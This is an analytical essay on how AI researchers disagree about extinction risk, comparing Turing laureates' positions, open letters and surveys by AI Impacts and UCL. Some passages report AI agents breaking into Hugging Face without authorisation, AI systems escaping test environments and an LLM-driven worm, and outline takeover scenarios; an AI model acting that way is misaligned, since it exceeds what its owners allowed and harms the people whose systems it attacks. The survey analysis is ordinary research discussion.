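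The first of those reasons ties LeCun's view of risk to his view of the technology. It is not enough on its own, because his company is trying to build what he thinks language models cannot become. Its approach, called JEPA, is meant to form an internal model of the world instead of predicting the next word. If it works, LeCun can no longer argue that the machines are too limited to worry about. He would then need his argument about gradual progress, or one he made at a conference in December 2015, when he said that AI would lack the drives that make people harm each other and that he saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars* that several other speakers disagreed with him. His conclusion has hardly changed in eleven years, although AI systems have changed greatly.

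In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had authorised them to. Hinton compared the attack to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and expects something nearer to Chernobyl this year or next, such as a temporary collapse of financial or energy systems. Bengio considers it the kind of autonomous action he had long expected. LeCun replied, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, that the agents did what their designers built them to do, in an environment that the company had failed to isolate properly. These accounts are factually compatible, because an agent can do exactly what its training encouraged and still do something its owners never wanted. The three men disagree about what to expect from more capable agents, which a single incident was unlikely to settle.

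Researchers from the same school split in much the same way on a panel in Las Vegas in August 2026. Hinton appeared with Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped deep learning break through. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that all three accepted the cybersecurity risks. Hinton called the recent escapes of AI systems from their test environments "scary" and described a computer worm that uses language models to find new security flaws as it spreads. Ng objected to "the story that generative AI is becoming a separate species". Li wanted "science, not science fiction", and called AI a tool.

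Ng and Hinton both distrusted AI companies but drew opposite conclusions about regulation. Ng said that leading AI laboratories spread fear to get laws against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hinton said that industries never want regulation, citing tobacco, and compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. LeCun is closer to Ng, because his main worry is that large firms will shape the rules to protect themselves.

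Ng has changed his position on jobs. At the 2015 conference he called unemployment the biggest challenge from AI and rejected LeCun's comparison with the steam engine, which had also destroyed jobs that the economy later replaced. In Las Vegas he played down the danger, citing a chief executive's survey in which AI had replaced only 1.4% of the people laid off, while Hinton took roughly Ng's earlier position. Ng stayed in the same school throughout, so his school cannot explain the change.

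### Marcus and Hinton answer the same warning

Marcus and Hinton seemed in 2023 to be rivals who had found common ground. In September 2026 both responded to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic on the 8th, warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, as NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reported. Hinton gave a BBC interview on the 9th. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) treated it as support for the warning, along with a statement from the safety researcher Paul Christiano that "most people could die". On the 10th, Marcus told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they need not worry about that particular scenario.

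Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he does not believe that they are trying to take over the world or will any time soon. Even if a superintelligence were hostile, he says, nobody has explained with any sophistication how it would kill every last human. Hinton had told the BBC that AI could use engineered viruses, cyberattacks, chaos caused "just by talking to people", and countless other means. These are ways to kill a great many people, but Marcus thinks the step from there to killing everyone remains unexplained. Hinton's reason for not waiting for an explanation is that there will be no second chance if AI takes control.

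They both still think AI has serious dangers and accuse its leading companies of recklessness. But Marcus now blames people who warn of extinction for making those companies richer, saying that each new alarm attracts more investment. On that point he is closer to Ng and LeCun than to Hinton. The technical opponents who shared concerns in 2023 still agree about misuse and corporate power, but largely no longer about extinction.

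### Outside the main rivalry

Russell was worried about AI before any of the Turing laureates publicly said they were. Before 2015, he argued that AI would probably succeed and that success without constraints would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits. To people who saw no conceivable danger for centuries, he replied that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford said that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms. Russell's argument would apply to any machine, with or without neural networks, that pursues an objective too cleverly for its makers to correct it, which may be why it appeals to people from several schools.

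Mitchell took the opposite side in the Munk Debate, held in Toronto in June 2023, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. She and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, so a critic of neural networks sided with one of their pioneers against another. Brooks, who spent decades building robots, has long considered AI a tool and dismissed talk of a takeover. In September 2025 he warned of a more immediate danger. He said people should stay at least three metres away from a full-size robot that walks on two legs, because it carries enough energy to hurt them badly if it falls.

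Sutton's position is the hardest to place on any scale of concern. At a conference in 2015 he said that advanced AIs "will not be under our control" and that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". He wanted social and legal arrangements that would make the outcome a good one, and added that ordinary humans would inevitably matter less. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable and that people can choose to welcome it. Sutton and Hinton could therefore agree that machines will probably come to outrank people but disagree about whether that is a disaster, and a question about probabilities alone would not reveal their disagreement.

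### How much nine cases can show

The Turing laureates' views show that a researcher's school does not determine their position on extinction risk, but they don't show how common each position is.

It is generous to treat the three laureates as a random sample of their school. If they were one, and a share *p* of the school feared extinction, the chance of a two-to-one split in either direction would be 3*p*(1 − *p*). That chance is 75% if half the school fears extinction, and still 27% if nine in ten members do, or only one in ten. A split among three people is therefore unsurprising even in a school whose members almost all agree.

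The whole table also provides little evidence of a difference between schools. Three of the nine researchers, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, treat extinction as a serious prospect. (Sutton expects humans to lose their primacy, but he does not present it as a catastrophe to prevent.) That makes two of the four connectionists and one of the other five, or 50% against 20%. If three "worried" labels were assigned to the nine at random, at least two would go to connectionists in 34 of the 84 possible combinations, or about 40% of the time. The result also depends on who is included. If Ng were replaced by Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who warned in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, three of the four connectionists would be worried.

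Selecting researchers by fame isn't neutral either. Journalists call people who will say something quotable, and a researcher who thinks the risk is fairly small, hard to judge and outside their field rarely makes the news. Campaigners select even more openly. For example, the website for the book against superintelligence quotes only people who are alarmed.

### From a list of names to a call for prohibition

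Public lists cover many more people than interviews do. The earliest of the four considered here, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015), is a collection of published remarks by prominent researchers, not a petition. The blogger Scott Alexander compiled it because he was tired of articles that quoted Ng and LeCun and concluded that real experts were not worried. He included professors at good universities who had highly cited papers, and respected industry scientists, if they had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a near-term singularity, meaning a sudden and rapid acceleration of technology.

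Ten living researchers qualified, and he added two dead ones, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten came from many parts of the field:

- Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on neural networks and Sutton on reinforcement learning.
- David McAllester had worked on automated reasoning and planning as well as machine learning, and Murray Shanahan on logic and robotics.
- Marcus Hutter and Andrew Davison used probabilistic methods, one for prediction and the other for robot vision.
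- Russell, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg and Steve Omohundro made up the rest.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio was among them. So concern in 2015 was fairly mixed across schools, and the connectionists the press quoted most were sceptics.

However, Alexander's criterion was flawed because it covered anyone with a strong view about a coming singularity, even people who looked forward to it. It included Sutton as well as Moravec, whose publisher described him as embracing a future in which robots are humanity's evolutionary heirs.

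Alexander himself doubted that duelling lists were the right picture, because he thought sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem without anyone panicking or banning research. Krakovna (2015) took this up in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. She concluded that researchers agreed that hype is bad and research into risks is good, though that agreement did not last.

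In March 2023 the same institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Bengio (a connectionist), Russell (a specialist in rational agents) and Marcus (a hybrid researcher) all signed it. Hinton, who expected China to carry on regardless, did not. LeCun announced that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise, and in April he and Ng broadcast a conversation in which they argued against a pause. The organisers had to remove some false names from the early list of signatories.

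The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, took more care with signatures when it released a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI in general, both signed. So did Ian Goodfellow and Bengio, who wrote the standard textbook on deep learning with a third co-author, and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton. The press release does not mention Sutton.

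These books cover many topics, and Russell and Norvig's has long chapters on logic. But most of the AI scientists near the top of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are best known for machine learning. The Center classes 30 of the first 50 signatories as AI scientists, and nearly half of those 30 are listed with a position at Google or its DeepMind laboratory, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic or xAI, all of which build neural networks. Symbolic research has some representation through McAllester, who also signed. He, Russell and Legg are on both this list and Alexander's.

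The press release noted that nobody from the leadership of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, had signed. Marcus did not sign the extinction statement either, as AFP pointed out that June. In the spring of 2023, Marcus signed only the pause letter and Hinton signed only the extinction statement. Someone who saw just one of the documents would think that whichever of them had signed it was the more worried.

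In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went well beyond both. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with politicians, religious figures and celebrities with very different views. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 sentence, did not sign this one. LeCun and Ng again did not sign. According to Alexander, both camps thought ten years earlier that demanding bans on AI research was idiotic. A ban on superintelligence is narrower, but the worried researchers of 2015 did not demand that either.

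### What a signature leaves out

A list of signatures shows how many people signed a statement, but not how many saw it or were competent to judge it. This is especially a problem when comparing schools. If 400 of 10,000 connectionists and 20 of 200 symbolic researchers signed a statement, the connectionists would look far more alarmed, even though only 4% of them had signed, compared with 10% of the symbolic researchers. Opposing lists don't solve the problem. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, gathered more than 1,300 signatures for a letter that presented AI as a force for good and rejected the idea of an existential threat. Comparing that total with the number of signatures on warnings about AI would not show how the profession divides, even if every signature were genuine.

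Most researchers who don't sign an open letter never say why. They may think the risk is imaginary, dislike the organisers, have an employer who would object, or not have read the invitation. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter, and people could easily have assumed he wasn't worried if he hadn't explained his decision. Less famous researchers are rarely asked to explain theirs.

The signatures are also ambiguous. Anyone who signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 presumably thought that AI could cause extinction and that something could be done about it, but the wording requires no particular probability. Among its signers, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put the chance of doom at over 80% in 2023. Legg, asked in 2011 about extinction after the arrival of roughly human-level AI, said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within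 ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. These estimates answer different questions and come from different years, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, people with such different estimates could all sign honestly, since even a 5% chance of human extinction is reason enough to call preventing it a priority.

They could also have different dangers in mind. One signer may fear an AI that escapes control, and another may fear a terrorist who uses AI. Ng would add that some have a commercial motive, since companies that warn of extinction may hope for rules that hurt their competitors. That may well be true of a few executives, but it is a poor explanation for Barto and Hinton, who had both retired, or for academics with no product to protect.

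The Center for AI Safety meant its statement to open up discussion and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe AI risks seriously, not to measure opinion. It wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about these risks. Common knowledge is what everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Two colleagues may each worry privately about extinction but keep quiet because each expects the other to laugh. A public list with respected names on it shows them that it is safe to speak, which an anonymous survey might not do even if it found that half their department was worried.

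There is some evidence that the problem was real. In a passage that Alexander quoted in 2015, Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately coming to think the issue serious. The survey by Michael and colleagues also found that NLP researchers misjudged what their colleagues believed. A few dozen verified names are enough to disprove the belief that no serious researcher is worried, even if the list doesn't show what share of researchers they represent.

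The defence works less well for the press release that accompanied the statement, in which the Center described the signers as a "historic coalition" that was "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems. Hundreds of signatures can make a concern respectable, but they can't establish that it is correct. A reader who sees them may also go from believing that hardly any experts are worried to believing that nearly all are, with no better evidence for the second belief than for the first.

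## Surveys that ask researchers for the probability of disaster

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey shows how many researchers were asked, and each can give a probability instead of a yes. Katja Grace, who heads the research project AI Impacts, has led four surveys of this kind since 2016. Her team gathered the latest answers in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026 in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

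The central question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Other respondents got one of two variants of the question. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

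The researchers answered well before the attack on Hugging Face and the public warnings of 2026, so they weren't reacting to that news. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has since put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. About half of the surveyed researchers had given a probability of at least 10%, though for a broader outcome than extinction.

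Opinion probably changed much less over the fourteen months than the median answer to the central question, which appears to have doubled from 5% in 2023. In 2023, 47% of respondents already gave at least 10%, and the median of 5% means that at least half gave 5% or less, so no more than about 3% were in between. With so few answers in between, the median jumps from 5% once the share giving at least 10% reaches half. For the three versions together, that share rose from roughly 47% to 51%.

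In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 authors and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies are publishing less at the conferences that supplied the names. Their underrepresentation matters for comparing schools because those companies all build neural networks. AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it had in 2023.

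### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team has documented the 2023 survey in most detail, and the other three were very similar. In October 2023 the team wrote individually to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. In 2022, 8% or 9% of recipients replied to the first invitations, and reminders raised the figure to about 17%.

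Before sending out the survey, the team had test respondents fill it in while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. Of the 2,778 people who took part, 95% reached the last page. Most questions each went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the team try several wordings of the same question on comparable groups.

Nearly everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. In one, they had to assume that HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, each person also got one of three direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace and colleagues obtained these answers:

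| What respondents gave a probability for | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

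Grace treats the similarity of these answers as a sign that the result is robust, but the answers aren't quite coherent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the answer to the question about control should be no higher than the answer to the question about AI advances in general. It was four points higher. With samples of this size the difference could be chance, but carefully worked-out probabilities would have differed in the opposite direction.

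Respondents also seemed less worried about extremely bad outcomes in general than about extinction in particular, although the survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. This is probably because the general question asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, which reminded them of the other four, while the direct questions about extinction presented only one frightening outcome.

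Individual answers varied widely. In the five-way question, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Overall, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI. Most respondents therefore differ from both LeCun, who is not concerned about extinction, and the campaigners who think it is nearly certain.

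The survey recorded the area of AI in which each respondent had worked longest, not their school, so its results don't show whether the schools agree.

### Similar numbers, different conclusions

The same respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one. They agreed much more about research on reducing AI's risks, with 70% saying that society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

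More than half of the respondents (55%) also said that concerns about future AI risks are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This can be consistent with the extinction figures, odd as the two look together, because a researcher could believe that the danger is real and that the public is afraid of the wrong thing.

Most of the researchers surveyed were more concerned about other harms than about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information such as deepfakes. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses. Marcus's 2023 worries about misinformation and deliberate misuse were thus close to the majority view.

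Alarm did not rise steadily across the earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome and 20% to an extremely good one. The median for the bad outcome was still 5% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for the good outcome had halved to 10%. As a group, respondents expected HLMI thirteen years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, yet the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The 10% median of 2024 comes from the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, which wasn't in the 2016 survey, so it isn't evidence that the 5% from 2016 has doubled.

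### What a change of wording can do

AI Impacts has tested its own survey questions for framing effects, which are changes in the answers caused by changes in wording or format, and has found large ones. The clearest effect is on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats describe the same curve of probability over time, so they should give the same result, but the 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years.

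Grace and colleagues combined the two formats into one forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance of existing by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, though neither thinks the chances are even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The published date of 2047 for a 50% chance of HLMI therefore reflects the analysts' choices as well as the researchers' opinions.

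The effect is larger when the question is about jobs. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every task. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 69 years to 56.

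Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that the questions differed in more than one word. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation version, respondents predicted when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off than reading the abstract word "task" does.

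Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. When asked directly, the group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and of full automation within 93 years. Effects this large from the way a question is asked could easily hide a real difference between two schools, or create a false one if the schools were asked different versions.

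The researchers who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, asked members of the public with college degrees about existential risk from AI, using more than one question format. Some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost a factor of a million, which is about the difference between 5% and 1 in 15 million.

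Critics conclude that people may write "5%" when they mean "hardly any chance". Grace replies that somebody who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that if 5% meant something tiny, the many answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to interpret. She also says that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably encountered other small probabilities while doing so, give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

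Her point about whole numbers is convincing but limited. Some of the 0% and 1% answers probably do stand for much smaller fractions, as she accepts, but they are already below the median, so lowering them would not change it. People who have thought more about the risk give higher numbers, but this is weaker evidence because people who are already afraid of something tend to think about it more.

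But the lightning test raises a different doubt from the one Grace answers. It suggests that people may have no settled figure in mind, so their answers depend largely on the format of the question. A percentage scale pulls estimates up towards whole numbers, while an example with six digits pulls them down. The test doesn't show which answer is nearer the truth. Grace and colleagues admit that a similar effect might influence AI researchers, though their mathematical training may protect them. AI Impacts could test this cheaply by giving the "1 in X" format to a random half of its next sample.

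### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey. If they are less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high. This kind of error is called non-response bias, and it arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't.

Grace defends the response rate as normal. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. This shows that AI Impacts did its job well, but a sample with a typical response rate can still be biased.

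Grace has better evidence about people who started the survey. If the questions about extinction had put sceptics off, many would have quit on reaching them, but 95% of those who answered anything got to the end. She also works out the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the published data, which is 5%, the same as the published median.

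The same worst-case reasoning is much less reassuring when it includes everyone who never started the survey. On the five-way question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If 100 researchers were invited and 15 replied, about 9 of those 15 would have given at least 5%. For the median of all 100 to stay at 5% or more, at least 41 of the other 85, or just over 48%, would have to do the same. If 48% of the nonrespondents would have given at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents, the median of the whole group would have been below 5%. A gap of ten percentage points between people who answer surveys and people who don't is plausible.

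Whether such a difference exists depends on why people didn't respond. Most had no way of knowing that the survey dealt with extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only the first three pages, which don't mention extinction until the third. A few people may have guessed the topic from the organisers' names. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rate was about the same for each version, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

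Grace's best-known reply addresses the opposite suspicion, that people who worry about AI were especially keen to take part. The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of committed safety researchers. Grace then looked only at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

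This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the result, since people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to be campaigning about it. But it can't rule out that sceptics declined to take part. Grace knows of a few who did, and a tiny informal poll suggested to her that as many as 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely. If 10% did, none of them would have given 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, and the other non-respondents are just like the respondents, then the share of the whole group giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not change. About one in six non-respondents would have to be refusers of this kind to lower the median.

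Some of the known response biases would tend to lower the survey's estimates of risk. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the people invited.

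Non-response is therefore a valid criticism of the exact median, but not of the broader finding that some people who work on AI take catastrophe seriously. If the researchers who didn't respond were only half as likely as the respondents to give 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, a third of the whole group would still do so. As a stronger test, Grace herself suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to see whether the extra people this attracts answer differently.

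### Funders and the word "extinction"

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI Impacts to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good and increasingly treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics say the movement's interest in speculative disasters distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

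Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias for a funder's sake. A critic needn't accept her account of her own motives. The project's openness is more reassuring, because Grace and her colleagues have published the anonymised answers and all the questions, so anyone who suspects them of manipulating the figures can recalculate them.

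However, recalculation can't correct for the choice of questions. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of human extinction or a similar outcome in four ways. For misinformation and inequality, they asked how much concern the scenarios deserved, but not how likely they were. As a result, newspapers can quote a percentage for human extinction but not for the spread of deepfakes. The choice of what to measure can reflect the interests of a survey's sponsors and authors even if nobody was dishonest.

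Scientific American also objects that naming extinction in the question may make it seem more plausible to someone who would otherwise have thought of unemployment or propaganda. Grace can reply that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction came up, and that four different questions produced similar answers. But all four contain the words "human extinction", so the similar answers do little to show how those words affect responses. Testing that would require a version with another example, or with none.

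Grace largely agrees with critics that the direct questions combine different outcomes. They cover extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", because she wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% or 10% is for extinction and how much is for permanent disempowerment. She says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and, in her experience, AI researchers more often express concern about those than about extinction. Headlines that give the survey's median as the chance of human extinction are therefore wrong, even if every respondent answered carefully.

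The last common objection is that these numbers have no basis, since no accepted model predicts what very advanced AI will do. Grace concedes that the forecasts aren't very reliable, and her papers cite the framing effects as evidence. She defends asking anyway, because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and a large group of informed people may guess better than whoever is in charge. Her argument is a fair defence of asking the question, but it gives little support for using 5% in a calculation as if it were an accident rate.

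### How other surveys compare

Zhang and colleagues asked about the same five outcomes in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They sampled researchers from the same two conferences as AI Impacts did in 2022, and 524 people, or about 20%, replied. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The dip has no obvious cause. The median is probably just unsteady, because people tend to choose 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and a modest number of them can move it from one of these to the next. Sceptics of AI Impacts might point to the higher response rate in 2019, but the 2016 survey also had a somewhat higher rate than the 2023 one and still produced 5%. In both surveys, the typical researcher gives a small but far from negligible probability to disaster, and it would be unwise to read more into the difference between 2%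 and 5%.

Researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 gave a chance of about one in three that the development of superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is much higher than the 5% and 2% figures mostly because it combines two categories. Those figures cover only the extreme outcome, while "bad" could mean a future that is merely worse than the present.

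A 10% estimate that circulated in the autumn of 2026 used an even lower threshold. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% if developers add no further safeguards. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a severe enough cyberattack on banks could qualify without killing anyone. The three 10% figures are estimates of different risks. Hinton's was for AI wiping out humanity, and AI Impacts' was for extinction or permanent disempowerment with no time limit.

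Some surveys offer worded answers instead of asking for probabilities, which makes them easier to answer but hides how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very good or fairly good, while only 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. A person who thinks a good future 70% likely and extinction 10% likely, for example, would naturally tick "good", and optimists surveyed by AI Impacts often had roughly such views. When Cybernews asked how plausible it was that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% of the same researchers said very plausible and another 33.3% said somewhat plausible.

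## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

Anyone who asks researchers for the probability of extinction has chosen the danger for them. A team at University College London (UCL) instead let researchers name their greatest worry themselves, and only about 3% of answers gave existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

### What the researchers wrote

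The UCL team found its respondents through arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team invited 99,516 of them at random and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, more than two years ago. That was before the attack on Hugging Face and before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

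The team analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people who worked in universities or research organisations. The sample included scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The team didn't record which technical school respondents belonged to. Symbolic researchers were probably scarce, because three of the four arXiv categories the team used consisted largely of neural-network research in those years, and the team didn't use arXiv's separate category for logic in computer science.

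Most respondents (3,718) wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the group then settled on 51 codes and gave each answer up to three. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, got 4.0%, and existential risk got 3.4%. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them.

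Some respondents rejected the extinction scenario outright. One, whose answer was classified under malicious use, worried about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit rather than about a superintelligence going rogue.

The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. AI Impacts counts severe disempowerment together with extinction, but the UCL team had separate codes for disempowerment (1.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and advanced AI (2.0%). Adding these to existential risk and alignment gives 12%, which is more than any single code. That is an upper limit, because one answer can have several codes and some of these answers have little to do with catastrophe, such as one that called AGI the most interesting worry. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Bad use of AI therefore ranks above loss of control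 whether or not the codes are merged, but by much less than the 3% suggests. The paper gives no kappa or similar figure for agreement between coders.

### Two response rates for one survey

O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%. Both are correct because they measure different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the completed replies (4.3% of those invited).

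AI Impacts also criticises the team for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. According to the paper, responses were included if people finished the survey and clicked "yes" on the consent form. The 1,058 people excluded presumably finished it without clicking "yes", which is a surprisingly large number.

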